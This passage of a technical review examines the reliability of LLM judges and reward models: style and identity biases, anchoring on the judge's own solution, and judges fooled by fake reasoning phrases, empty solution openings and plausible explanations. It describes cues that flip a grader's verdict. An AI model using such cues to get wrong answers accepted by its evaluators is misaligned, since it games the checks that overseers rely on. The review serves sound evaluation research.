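Wang, Donoway and Murfet instead reweighted the training pairs and retrained the model. They estimated how each pair affected the model's losses on the three RM-Bench splits, then used those estimates to choose weights that should improve results on hard pairs but worsen them on easy ones. The hard score rose by 14 points and the easy score fell by 14. Since the method used the benchmark's own splits as its target, some of the improvement may be specific to RM-Bench.

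In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) reduced five scalar models' dependence on features such as length, confidence and flattery by editing only each model's final layer. The models' average hard score rose from 52.5% to 60.8%.

These methods can make a scalar model less biased towards style, but the corrected GRM and Gemma models still scored only about 70% on normal pairs, compared with 85.4% for the distilled RM-R1. Reasoning judges have a clearer advantage in finding errors.

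### JudgeBiasBench

RM-Bench covers only length and formatting, while JudgeBiasBench, the test set from Zhou and colleagues, covers 12 biases. For each bias, they sampled 500 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. In every test except the one for length, they excluded pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one, so that length would not distort the results.

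They added the cues in four ways:

- For seven features of style and content, such as length, formatting, citations and assertive tone, a model removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one.
- For the two context biases, they left the answers alone and added text around them, such as a claim that most people prefer the worse answer.
- For position, they moved the worse answer to first place.
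- For gender and race, they put a statement such as "I am a woman" at the start of the better answer.

A stronger model then filtered the rewritten pairs and the pairs with identity statements. This removed 209 of the 500 length pairs, more than for any other bias, and left 4,504 pairs in total.

The table shows the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong when the cue was introduced. The last column is a simple average over the nine features inside the answers. It leaves out position and the two context biases because scalar models score each answer alone.

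| Judge | Length | Formatting | Assertive tone | Majority | Position | Nine features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 19.5% | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 15.1% | 7.9% | 12.3% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 22.6% | 25.4% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.2% | 42.2% | 23.3% | 31.0% | 30.0% | 25.5% |
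| Prometheus 7B v2 | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 25.2% | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 22.2% | 7.0% | – | – | 11.9% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning helps reduce bias, and they count the first three models as reasoning judges. These models have the lowest overall rates among the judges that write text, between 10.2% and 12.3%. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, a large model without long reasoning, has nearly the same rate, 12.4%, and most of that comes from position bias. On the nine features inside the answers, it did better than both DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini.

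Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, also did well. Its developers trained it on 26 million preference pairs, and Zhou and colleagues attribute its robustness to the amount and quality of that data. Older scalar models of about the same size did much worse.

The reasoning models most clearly outperformed Kimi-K2 on position, followed by the claim about the majority. They had no consistent advantage on assertive tone. When the wrong answer sounded confident, the three reasoning models lost between 5.9% and 11.6% of their correct verdicts, compared with 9.0% for Kimi-K2 and 7.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so its low rates are weaker evidence that reasoning helps than those of the other two reasoning models.

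o4-mini had particular trouble with length and with identity statements. It lost 25.5% of its correct verdicts when the better answer began with a statement about race. This doesn't have to be prejudice, because a sentence such as "I am black" is out of place in most answers, and a judge might mark it down as irrelevant. Adding an equally irrelevant but neutral sentence would help to separate the two explanations.

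Prometheus and most of the other judges fine-tuned on evaluation data were among the most biased in the test. They are older than the trained reasoning judges discussed above. The test did not include RM-R1, J1 or JudgeLRM, so it provides no direct evidence of how they handle an assertive tone.

### Training on biased examples

Zhou and colleagues also trained their own reasoning judge, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. They ran the same procedure twice, once with ordinary preference pairs and once with some biased pairs added, which helps separate the effect of reasoning from that of the data. For most of the biased pairs, GPT-4o wrote an extra wrong answer that contained a subtle error and made the biasing feature prominent. The judge first imitated a small number of GPT-4o's reasoning traces and was then trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a penalty of 0.5 for the wrong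 format.

RMB in the table is another benchmark for reward models. In the last four rows, a pair counts as correct only if the judge is right in both orders.

| Measure | Untrained | Ordinary pairs | With biased pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts lost to cues | 26.9% | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| Accuracy without cues | 71.7% | 73.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy with cues | 61.4% | 64.9% | 77.4% |
| RewardBench | 68.3% | 80.4% | 79.7% |
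| JudgeBench | 37.1% | 53.4% | 49.7% |
| RMB | 59.3% | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| RM-Bench | 45.8% | 61.8% | 59.3% |

Training on ordinary pairs made the judge much more accurate on most of the general benchmarks but reduced its sensitivity to cues by only 6 points. Training on the biased pairs reduced it by another 10 points but lowered the judge's scores on the general benchmarks by 0.7 to 3.7 points.

The biased pairs worked at least as well without reasoning. In a scalar judge built from the same Qwen model, adding the pairs and changing the training objective to use them cut the share of correct verdicts lost from 33.3% to 12.2%. The judge's JudgeBench score fell by 2.6 points, while its scores on the other three general benchmarks rose slightly.

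As with Wang, Lou and colleagues' worked examples, the judges may have learned to go against the cue. With the cues, the reasoning judge was right on 77.4% of pairs and the scalar judge on 80.5%. Without them, accuracy fell to 72.1% and 75.5%. The cue was on a wrong answer in both the extra training examples and the test, so a judge could do well by marking down anything assertive, well formatted or full of citations.

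The rewriting might also have made some wrong answers easier to spot, but the pairs were harder for the untrained judge with the cues. RM-Bench's easy split could help settle this for length and formatting, but Zhou and colleagues report only overall scores. The reasoning judge's overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell by 2.5 points with the biased pairs.

The figures above come from training on one biased pair for every four ordinary ones, and that small share was enough. With equal numbers of each, cues still overturned 11.9% of the judge's correct verdicts, and its RMB score fell to 53.2%, below its 59.3% before any training.

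## Should a judge solve the problem before grading an answer?

A judge should solve the problem first if the question has one right answer and the judge can probably find it. In a small 2023 experiment, GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes grading maths when it solved the problem first. But a judge with a wrong solution tends to reject correct answers and accept answers with the same mistake. On questions with many good answers, even a correct solution can mislead the judge.

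### Maths grading in MT-Bench

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes misjudged maths problems it could solve. In one problem, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. As judge, GPT-4 correctly worked out subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but wrote that they add up to $295 and chose that answer. When the researchers asked it the same question without showing it the chatbots' answers, it got $280.

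A language model predicts each word from all the text before it, so when a judge's prompt includes the answers it is grading, its own solution depends on those answers as well as on the question. With "$295" in the prompt, the model was more likely to write "$295" as the total. In another example, both chatbots gave the same wrong answer to a logic puzzle about the price of fruit. GPT-4 agreed with them, although it solved the puzzle when it hadn't seen their answers.

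Zheng and colleagues compared three prompts on ten maths questions. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, giving 20 verdicts per prompt. A verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

| Prompt | What GPT-4 does | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Compares the answers, explains briefly and gives a verdict | 14 of 20 |
| Chain of thought | Solves the question with both answers in view, then compares | 6 of 20 |
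| Reference-guided | Solves the question separately, then sees its solution next to the answers | 3 of 20 |

The default prompt already asked for an explanation, so the drop from 14 failures to 6 probably came from solving the problem rather than from reasoning in general. With the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4 often repeated a chatbot's mistake in its own working. Solving the question separately prevents this copying, but the evidence that it works better is weak, because a difference of three verdicts could come from just two questions.

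The reference in the last prompt was GPT-4's own answer, which could be wrong. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) checked the GPT-4 reference answers that MT-Bench supplies for its 40 maths and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

### Solving inside the trace

RM-R1 prompts the judge to classify each question as "reasoning" or "chat". For a reasoning question, the judge writes its own solution and then evaluates both answers against it. For a chat question, it writes weighted criteria instead. Both answers are in the prompt from the start, as in MT-Bench's chain-of-thought prompt, so the judge can still copy a mistake from them. Reinforcement learning may discourage this, since copying a mistake will often lead to a wrong verdict.

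Chen, Li and colleagues tested several versions of the 32B judge on RewardBench:

| Version | Maths and code | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| The same, with written criteria | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| The same, with questions sorted into two types | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| Full RM-R1, which adds distillation | 95.2% | 91.4% |

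Reinforcement learning produced most of the gain in maths and code. No version is labelled as adding only the solving step, and the closest is the one that sorts questions, which makes clear to the judge when to solve the problem. Sorting added 2.1 points in maths and code, about half of which disappeared in the full model. The judge may have learned to solve problems from reinforcement learning without being told to, so the small gain from sorting doesn't show that solving has little value.

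Something like this seems to have happened with J1. Whitehouse and colleagues found that it came to write its own reference answers in its traces and compare them with the candidates. The traces were richer with a simple instruction to think than with an instruction to plan the evaluation first.

J1's gains are roughly what we would expect if solving the problem first helped. On PPE Correctness, training raised the 8B judge's accuracy from 62.9% to 70.0% on competition maths and from 56.3% to 65.6% on college-level exam questions. On GPQA, whose graduate-level science questions are very hard for a model of this size, accuracy rose only from 51.4% to 53.2%. However, J1's training data also included maths problems, so the maths gain could partly reflect practice with similar questions.

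### What a wrong solution costs

The cost of solving first is that the judge anchors on its own solution, much as people anchor on the first number they hear. Imagine a judge that accepts an answer only if it matches its own. Its solve rate is the share of problems it solves, and its match rate is how often its answer matches the candidate's when both are wrong. If the judge is equally likely to solve a problem whether or not the candidate got it right:

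- Correct answers accepted = solve rate
- Wrong answers accepted = (1 − solve rate) × match rate

Suppose the judge solves 70% of problems and accepts only answers that match its own. It accepts 70% of correct answers and rejects the other 30% because its own solution is wrong. If errors are independent and the judge and candidate give the same answer 30% of the time when both are wrong, the judge accepts 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of wrong answers. If they tend to make the same mistakes and that match rate is 80%, it accepts 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. If the candidate is right half the time, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would rise from 11% to 26%.

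Real problems also differ in difficulty, and the judge is more likely to fail on those the candidate gets wrong. Suppose the candidate answers two-thirds of the problems correctly, and the judge solves 85% of those but only 40% of the rest. The judge's overall solve rate is still 70%, but with a match rate of 80%, it now accepts 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of wrong answers.

A judge that is better at solving the problems rejects fewer correct answers and accepts fewer wrong ones. If it had a 90% chance of solving each problem, and its wrong answers matched the wrong answers it was grading 80% of the time, it would accept 90% of correct answers and 8% of wrong ones.

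Real judges don't always stick to their own solutions. A judge may correct its mistake after reading a correct answer, which would make it more accurate than its solve rate suggests. But a judge that revises its solution this way can also be misled by a persuasive wrong answer.

### Can a judge grade what it cannot solve?

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* around this question. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Each of the 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect GPT-4o answer, so the two are similar in style. A judge generally gets credit only if it picks the correct answer in both orders of presentation.

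GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a basic prompt that asked for no explanation, and 56.6% with a prompt that told it to write its own answer first and then analyse both candidates. This gain of about 20 pairs combines the effects of solving and explaining. The score rose from 66.1% to 75.0% in maths but fell by one pair in coding, from 61.9% to 59.5%. A judge that tossed a coin each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing the basic prompt's result as no better than random guessing.

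They also had four models answer the questions themselves and compared this with their accuracy as judges:

| Model | All: solves | All: judges | Maths: solves | Maths: judges | Coding: solves | Coding: judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
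| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

(The paper gives 63.3% for Llama's solving in maths and 67.9% in reasoning, but the two columns seem to be swapped. With 56 maths questions, 38 correct answers would give 67.9%, and no whole number would give 63.3%.)

Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is closely tied to its ability to solve. The overall scores for judging and solving are similar, but within subjects they differ widely, and in opposite directions. All four models were better at judging maths than at doing it, probably because reading two worked answers, one of them correct, helps a judge that would fail alone. In coding, all four were worse at judging than at writing programs. One reason might be that two correct programs can look completely different, so a judge can't just check whether a candidate's program matches its own. The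 problem can be overcome, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.9% in coding with the same judging prompt. On knowledge questions, where there is less to work out, it scored only 59.1%.

Conventional reward models can't write solutions, yet the five that Tan and colleagues tested scored between 59% and 64%. Their lead over GPT-4o, which scored 56.6%, is less impressive than it looks, because the order of the answers can't affect a reward model, so guessing would earn it 50%. Still, the scores show that a judge can do better than chance on hard questions without explicitly solving them.

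#### *No Free Labels*

Krumdick and colleagues tested the effect of the judge's own solution more directly. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers. One question was about how a telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts. Six language models answered these questions and the 40 from MT-Bench, and human experts marked all 1,200 responses. Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written reference. The judges could reason before their verdicts, and each verdict was the majority of five attempts.

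GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, close to the imaginary judge's 70%. The researchers measured its agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response, using its own answer as the reference. Kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others.

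Difficulty may explain some of that gap, since mistakes are harder to spot on hard questions. But it can't explain all of it, because a human-written reference restored much of the agreement on the questions the judges had got wrong. Even Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference could outperform GPT-4o without one.

The best evidence of anchoring comes from references that the researchers made wrong on purpose. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was as follows:

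| Reference shown to the judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, checked and correct | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The judges did worse with a wrong reference than with none, but an irrelevant reference did no harm. They evidently relied on any reference that seemed to fit the question. A judge might rely less on a solution in its own trace than on one the prompt presents as a reference, but GPT-4o's 0.16 suggests that its own wrong answers also seriously impaired its grading.

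#### When solving is impossible

Much stronger models have the same problem when they lack the information they need. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a type of device. They calculated the answers from a database of 45,441 device records, and a judge without those records can't work out such a median by reasoning.

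The strongest judge tested was Claude Opus 5.5. Its kappa was 0.98 with the right answer in the prompt and 0.56 with only the question and the candidate's answer. Without the right answer, it rejected 30.7% of correct answers and accepted 11.1% of wrong ones. Those error rates are close to the 30% and 9% in the worked example with independent errors, but only by coincidence, because Claude had no way to calculate most of the answers. Giving it up to eight passages from the literature barely helped, because the median of hundreds of results can't be worked out from a few passages.

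Checking a candidate's method was more useful. One of the systems answered by querying the database. Claude accepted 46.6% of its wrong answers when given no further information, 26.0% when it could see the queries and their results, and 0.8% when the prompt included the correct answer. With the queries visible, it caught mistakes such as calculating a mean instead of a median, which a judge can spot without knowing the final answer.

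### Does anchoring favour the judge's own model family?

In theory, solving the problem first should bias a judge towards models from its own family. Models from the same family learn from similar data, so they may make the same mistakes. If so, their answers would match the judge's more often, and the judge would accept more of their wrong answers, even without recognising or preferring their style. None of the studies in this section isolates that effect, although several have relevant results.

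Tan and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers written by GPT-4o, then on a second set written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. Favouritism can't explain Claude's drop, because Claude wrote both answers in each of the new pairs. The researchers chose questions that Claude answered inconsistently, so its own solutions would often have been wrong. The result suggests that solving first is least reliable on questions that are hard for the judge's own model.

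The solar-cell study has a more suggestive result. Qwen3-14B wrote the answers for all six systems that Han and colleagues tested. When the same model judged these answers without seeing the correct ones, it accepted 45.7% of the wrong answers overall, but 67.9% of the wrong answers it had written from memory. Those are the answers it would be most likely to produce on its own. It ranked the system that answered from memory first of the six, although only 4.2% of that system's answers were right.

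Shared mistakes could explain this, but so could leniency towards plausible answers. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, accepted even more of the wrong answers from memory (91.3%). A proper test would compare how often the judge accepts wrong answers from its own family and equally plausible wrong answers from other families, both with and without solving the problem first.

Using a judge from another model family would not necessarily fix this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts by one judging model on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Three LLM judges, including Gemini and DeepSeek models, repeated 55.8% of its errors, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. These errors were in grading rather than in solving problems, but they suggest that models from different companies often make mistakes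 on the same cases.

A correct reference answer might reduce self-preference as well as error. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human graders did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but they considered the data too limited to establish self-preference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference when judges had correct answers to compare with. Its judges also graded accurately on questions they had answered wrongly themselves.

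### Questions with more than one good answer

A candidate answer can differ from a correct solution and still be right if the solution covers only some of the acceptable answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that, out of 624 answers, judging against references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match was therefore much stronger evidence that an answer was right than a mismatch was that it was wrong.

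The study also looked at 26 answers that the reference-based labels marked as wrong but human annotators considered correct. LLM judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from judges that saw retrieved facts.

Summaries are an even clearer case, since a news article has many good summaries. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked judges to find errors in summaries. When the judges were shown the original article, a larger share of the errors they reported were real. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement, perhaps because the judges treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

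Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a reference rather than asking it to write one. A summary the judge wrote itself would probably be at least as misleading, because it would be only one of many possible good answers and might also contain errors.

For chat questions, RM-R1 avoids part of this problem by writing criteria instead of a solution, but the judge still has to rely on its own knowledge to apply them. In an example from Chen, Li and colleagues, the judge made accuracy the most important criterion for a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. It then marked down one answer partly for listing vision loss, on the grounds that this was not typical of the disease. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss, so the judge may have penalised the answer for a true statement.

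## Are judges swayed by text that looks like reasoning?

Judges accept many more wrong answers when those answers come with plausible reasoning. Stock phrases such as "let me think" have a smaller and less certain effect. Two studies suggest that reasoning models are especially vulnerable to such text, but their data support this only weakly.

The reasoning in question here is part of the answer, or of the prompt around it. The judge reads it but doesn't write it.

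### "Let me think about it"

Wang, Lou and colleagues argued that reasoning models prefer the later of two answers because their training examples contain long reasoning that leads up to a final answer. To test this, they put the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The judges then chose the second answer more often, an effect the researchers called superficial reflection bias.

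DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a dedicated reasoning model, again showed a similar pattern to R1. If their shared training data is responsible, a judge could have this bias even if it doesn't reason before its verdict. The test also didn't include a neutral phrase for comparison, such as "here is the next answer", which might have drawn just as much attention to the second answer.

*Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, defines fake reasoning bias as favouring the surface structure of reasoning even when the logic is flawed. In the pilot, nine models chose between a right and a wrong answer to each of 100 history questions. The wrong answer always came second, and the researchers inserted "let me think" just before it.

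| Model | Reasoning model? | Accuracy without the phrase | With it | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 7B | Yes | 53% | 48% | 62% |
| R1 distilled, 14B | Yes | 70% | 64% | 71% |
| R1 distilled, 32B | Yes | 86% | 84% | 89% |
| R1 distilled, 70B | Yes | 57% | 60% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 77% | 81% | 91% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 77% | 67% | 62% |
| o1 | Yes | 89% | 83% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 82% | 85% | 95% |
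| GPT-4o | No | 89% | 88% | 99% |

Wang, Tang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more easily swayed, but their results are mixed. Five of the seven reasoning models became less accurate, while R1 and its 70B distilled version became more accurate.

Even the largest drop in accuracy, o1-mini's 10 points, could be due to chance. The model changed 38 verdicts, about 24 towards the wrong answer and 14 towards the right one. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in seven. The o1 row can't be quite right, because losing 6 points on 100 questions requires at least six changed verdicts, and only four changed if 96% stayed the same.

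### Six kinds of fake reasoning

The main experiment tested 17 models on eight datasets of 100 pairs each. The datasets were the four preference sets and four factual subjects from the earlier study, but each factual question had two options instead of ten.

Three of the six cues were short phrases between the answers, such as "wait wait" or "However, on the second thought", with the wrong answer again in second place. This table averages the results over the three phrases:

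| Measure | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data: accuracy without a cue | 73.8% | 68.8% |
| Preference data: accuracy with a cue | 66.4% | 63.7% |
| Preference data: same verdict | 80% | 75% |
| Factual data: accuracy without a cue | 86.0% | 81.5% |
| Factual data: accuracy with a cue | 82.5% | 78.9% |
| Factual data: same verdict | 88% | 84% |

(The paper also lists average falls in accuracy, some of which are larger than its own accuracy figures imply. They too are at least as large for non-reasoning models as for reasoning models on nearly every dataset.)

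Wang, Tang and colleagues call non-reasoning models more robust because those models changed fewer verdicts, but the same models also lost slightly more accuracy. If the phrases had only pushed judges towards the wrong answer, accuracy would have fallen by as much as the share of changed verdicts. On the preference data, reasoning models changed about 25% of their verdicts and lost 5 points, while non-reasoning models changed about 20% and lost 7. Most of the reasoning models' changes must have cancelled out, which looks more like random variation, which the sampling settings allowed, than a stronger effect of the phrases.

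The other three cues were longer, came after both answers and always supported the wrong one:

- Shallow reasoning is a single sentence, for example that most experts agree on B.
- Deep reasoning is a flawed argument in several steps.
- Fake reflection starts with the right answer, reconsiders and ends with the wrong one.

The detailed results cover Truthy-DPO and chemistry. The comparison is rough because the first row comes from the test of short phrases, which used a fixed answer order.

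| Added text | Truthy-DPO: non-reasoning | Truthy-DPO: reasoning | Chemistry: non-reasoning | Chemistry: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 63% | 78% | 76% |
| Shallow reasoning | 49% | 44% | 42% | 55% |
| Deep reasoning | 60% | 60% | 43% | 59% |
| Fake reflection | 56% | 53% | 39% | 58% |

On Truthy-DPO, the most damaging text contained the least reasoning. It appealed to experts or common opinion, which is the familiar authority or bandwagon cue. Both groups dropped 3 to 10 points when shown texts that imitated step-by-step thought.

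In chemistry, all three texts greatly worsened judges' performance, but the effect was much smaller for reasoning models. This fits the earlier finding that judges are less swayed by misleading cues on questions they can solve themselves.

The group averages also mix models of very different strength, since four of the ten reasoning models are distilled versions of R1. Comparing reasoning models with related non-reasoning models gives a different result on Truthy-DPO. R1 tied with DeepSeek-V3 under shallow reasoning and beat it under the other two texts. GPT-5 beat its non-reasoning chat version under all three. QwQ-32B did worse than Qwen2.5-32B under shallow reasoning (47% against 51%) but better under fake reflection (66% against 46%). These figures are accuracies, not losses in accuracy, so the reasoning models may have been better at the task to begin with. Still, they give little reason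 to think that reasoning made these models more easily swayed.

#### Prompts that warn the judge

Wang, Tang and colleagues also tried warning judges about superficial cues or asking them to reflect on their own reasoning. They report that self-reflection lowered reasoning models' accuracy on Truthy-DPO by up to 8 points, and take this as a sign that reflection can backfire. The whole drop comes from o1-mini, whose accuracy supposedly fell from 99% to 20%. The other nine reasoning models averaged 65% without self-reflection and 66% with it.

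It is also doubtful that self-reflection reduced bias in chemistry. With "wait wait" between the answers, the self-reflection prompt raised reasoning models' accuracy from 77% to 87%. But the models had scored 76% without "wait wait", so the cue hadn't lowered their accuracy. The prompt probably just made them better at chemistry.

#### What the traces contain

The paper's published traces don't show the effect it reports, that short cues make reasoning models more confident and flip their answers. R1 gives the right answer about the deep web with or without the cue. QwQ-32B's answer about proteins changes from B to A, but only because the two options have swapped places. In the third example, R1 chooses the first answer after the cue, which is the opposite of superficial reflection bias.

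The traces for longer texts are more convincing. When the prompt stated that many experts preferred answer A, R1 repeated the claim and wrote that it still needed to reason it through, but ended up explaining that "Experts probably prefer A because it's solution-oriented." This is close to what the rationalisation hypothesis predicts, although it is only one trace.

### Empty openings

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) found that openings that merely promise a solution can also fool generative judges into marking an answer correct. These judges had the correct answer in the prompt and only had to say whether the response matched it.

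Retraining almost eliminated the problem. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 that they had cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the empty responses before training, 1.1% after training on the ordinary answers alone, and 0.1% after training on the full set. Most of the improvement therefore came from the ordinary answers. Adding the shortened answers barely lowered agreement with human graders (Cohen's kappa), from 0.91 to 0.90.

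Making the judge reason was a much less reliable defence. Zhao and colleagues had each judge write five chains of thought and took the majority verdict. Qwen2.5-72B then accepted 50.9% of empty responses, down from 66.8%, but the 7B model accepted 40.4%, up from 12.6%.

### Real reasoning behind wrong answers

Judges often see the reasoning that led to an answer, though most will never see a planted "wait, wait, wait". *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested how seeing that reasoning affects their verdicts. A model answered 500 questions from each of four datasets, and judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning. They had to say "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without writing any reasoning first.

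Qwen3-8B got 76.8% of the answers wrong on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Tu and colleagues define "overconfidence" as the share of all answers that were wrongly accepted. The table instead divides by either the number of wrong answers or the number of right answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer alone | With reasoning | Right answers accepted: answer alone | With reasoning |
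|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| GLM4-32B | 61% | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

The weaker judges became much more lenient. One answer misidentified the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. Its reasoning first placed the song on the wrong album, but the rest was coherent. Tu and colleagues think reasoning like this misleads weak judges because each step fits the one before.

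GLM4-Z1, the reasoning counterpart of GLM4-32B, was the stricter judge in both conditions. But showing the judges the reasoning raised GLM4-Z1's acceptance of wrong answers by 38 points, compared with 22 for GLM4-32B. This is some evidence that a reasoning model can be more easily swayed, but it comes from one pair of models, and GLM4-Z1 wasn't asked to reason before judging.

The strongest judges showed the opposite effect on these answers. But better-written reasoning could mislead them too. With answers and traces from DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 12% to 63%, and GPT-4o's from 17% to 87%.

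Seeing a model's reasoning seems to help judges more in maths, but partly because most of the answers are right. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered school-level maths problems, seeing its reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 66.4% to 95.0%. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored 95.6%. Of the 22 wrong answers, GPT-4o accepted 5 without the reasoning and 16 with it.

A harder maths set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers gives a fairer test. On that set, Qwen3-14B's accuracy as a judge fell from 80% to 56% when it was given the reasoning, and GPT-4o's fell from 96% to 90%.

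#### Changing the reasoning

Tu and colleagues also edited the traces to find out what the judges were responding to. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They then made some or all of the statements false, for instance by changing 365 days to 100. These are the shares of all answers accepted on Natural Questions, of which 44.8% were right in this sample:

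| Judge | Original reasoning | True statements at the start | True statements at the end | False statements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that both fluency and factual accuracy matter. The effect of accuracy is less clear, because GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers with the false statements than with the true ones. Irrelevant statements reduced acceptance the most, especially when they came at the start. Tu and colleagues compare this to how people who find an early mistake distrust everything after it.

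This doesn't show that the judges were examining the reasoning well. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% of answers after true statements were inserted, so it must have rejected almost all the correct ones. Adding an irrelevant fact about the Earth's orbit to a correct answer about who appeared in a music video doesn't make that answer wrong.

### A lower bar for acceptance

Accepting more answers is not the same as judging them worse. A judge could keep its ability to separate right from wrong and simply require less evidence before it says yes. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, distinguish the two with signal detection theory. Let W be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects:

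- Discrimination: d′ = z(W) − z(R)
- Bar for acceptance: c = ½[z(W) + z(R)]

The function z converts a share into its position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge that can't tell right from wrong has a d′ of 0. A lower c means a judge accepts more readily.

Cai and colleagues had 14 judges assess answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans, varying the explanation while keeping each answer the same. On average, judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones when there was no explanation. When they saw the answering model's chain of thought, they rejected 28.6% of wrong answers and 11.7% of right ones. With these averages in the formulas, c falls from about −0.5 to −0.9, which means the judges became more willing to accept answers. d′ barely moves, from about 0.5 to 0.6, so they did not get clearly better or worse at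 telling right answers from wrong ones.

Twelve of the 14 judges became more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the extra right answers they accepted made up for most of the extra wrong ones. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

The judges' reactions depended on what the explanation said. Generic text made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. Cai and colleagues tried 41 rhetorical techniques, which on average worked about as well as a plain justification. They also found that telling judges to be cautious, or to solve the question first, gave only limited and inconsistent protection.

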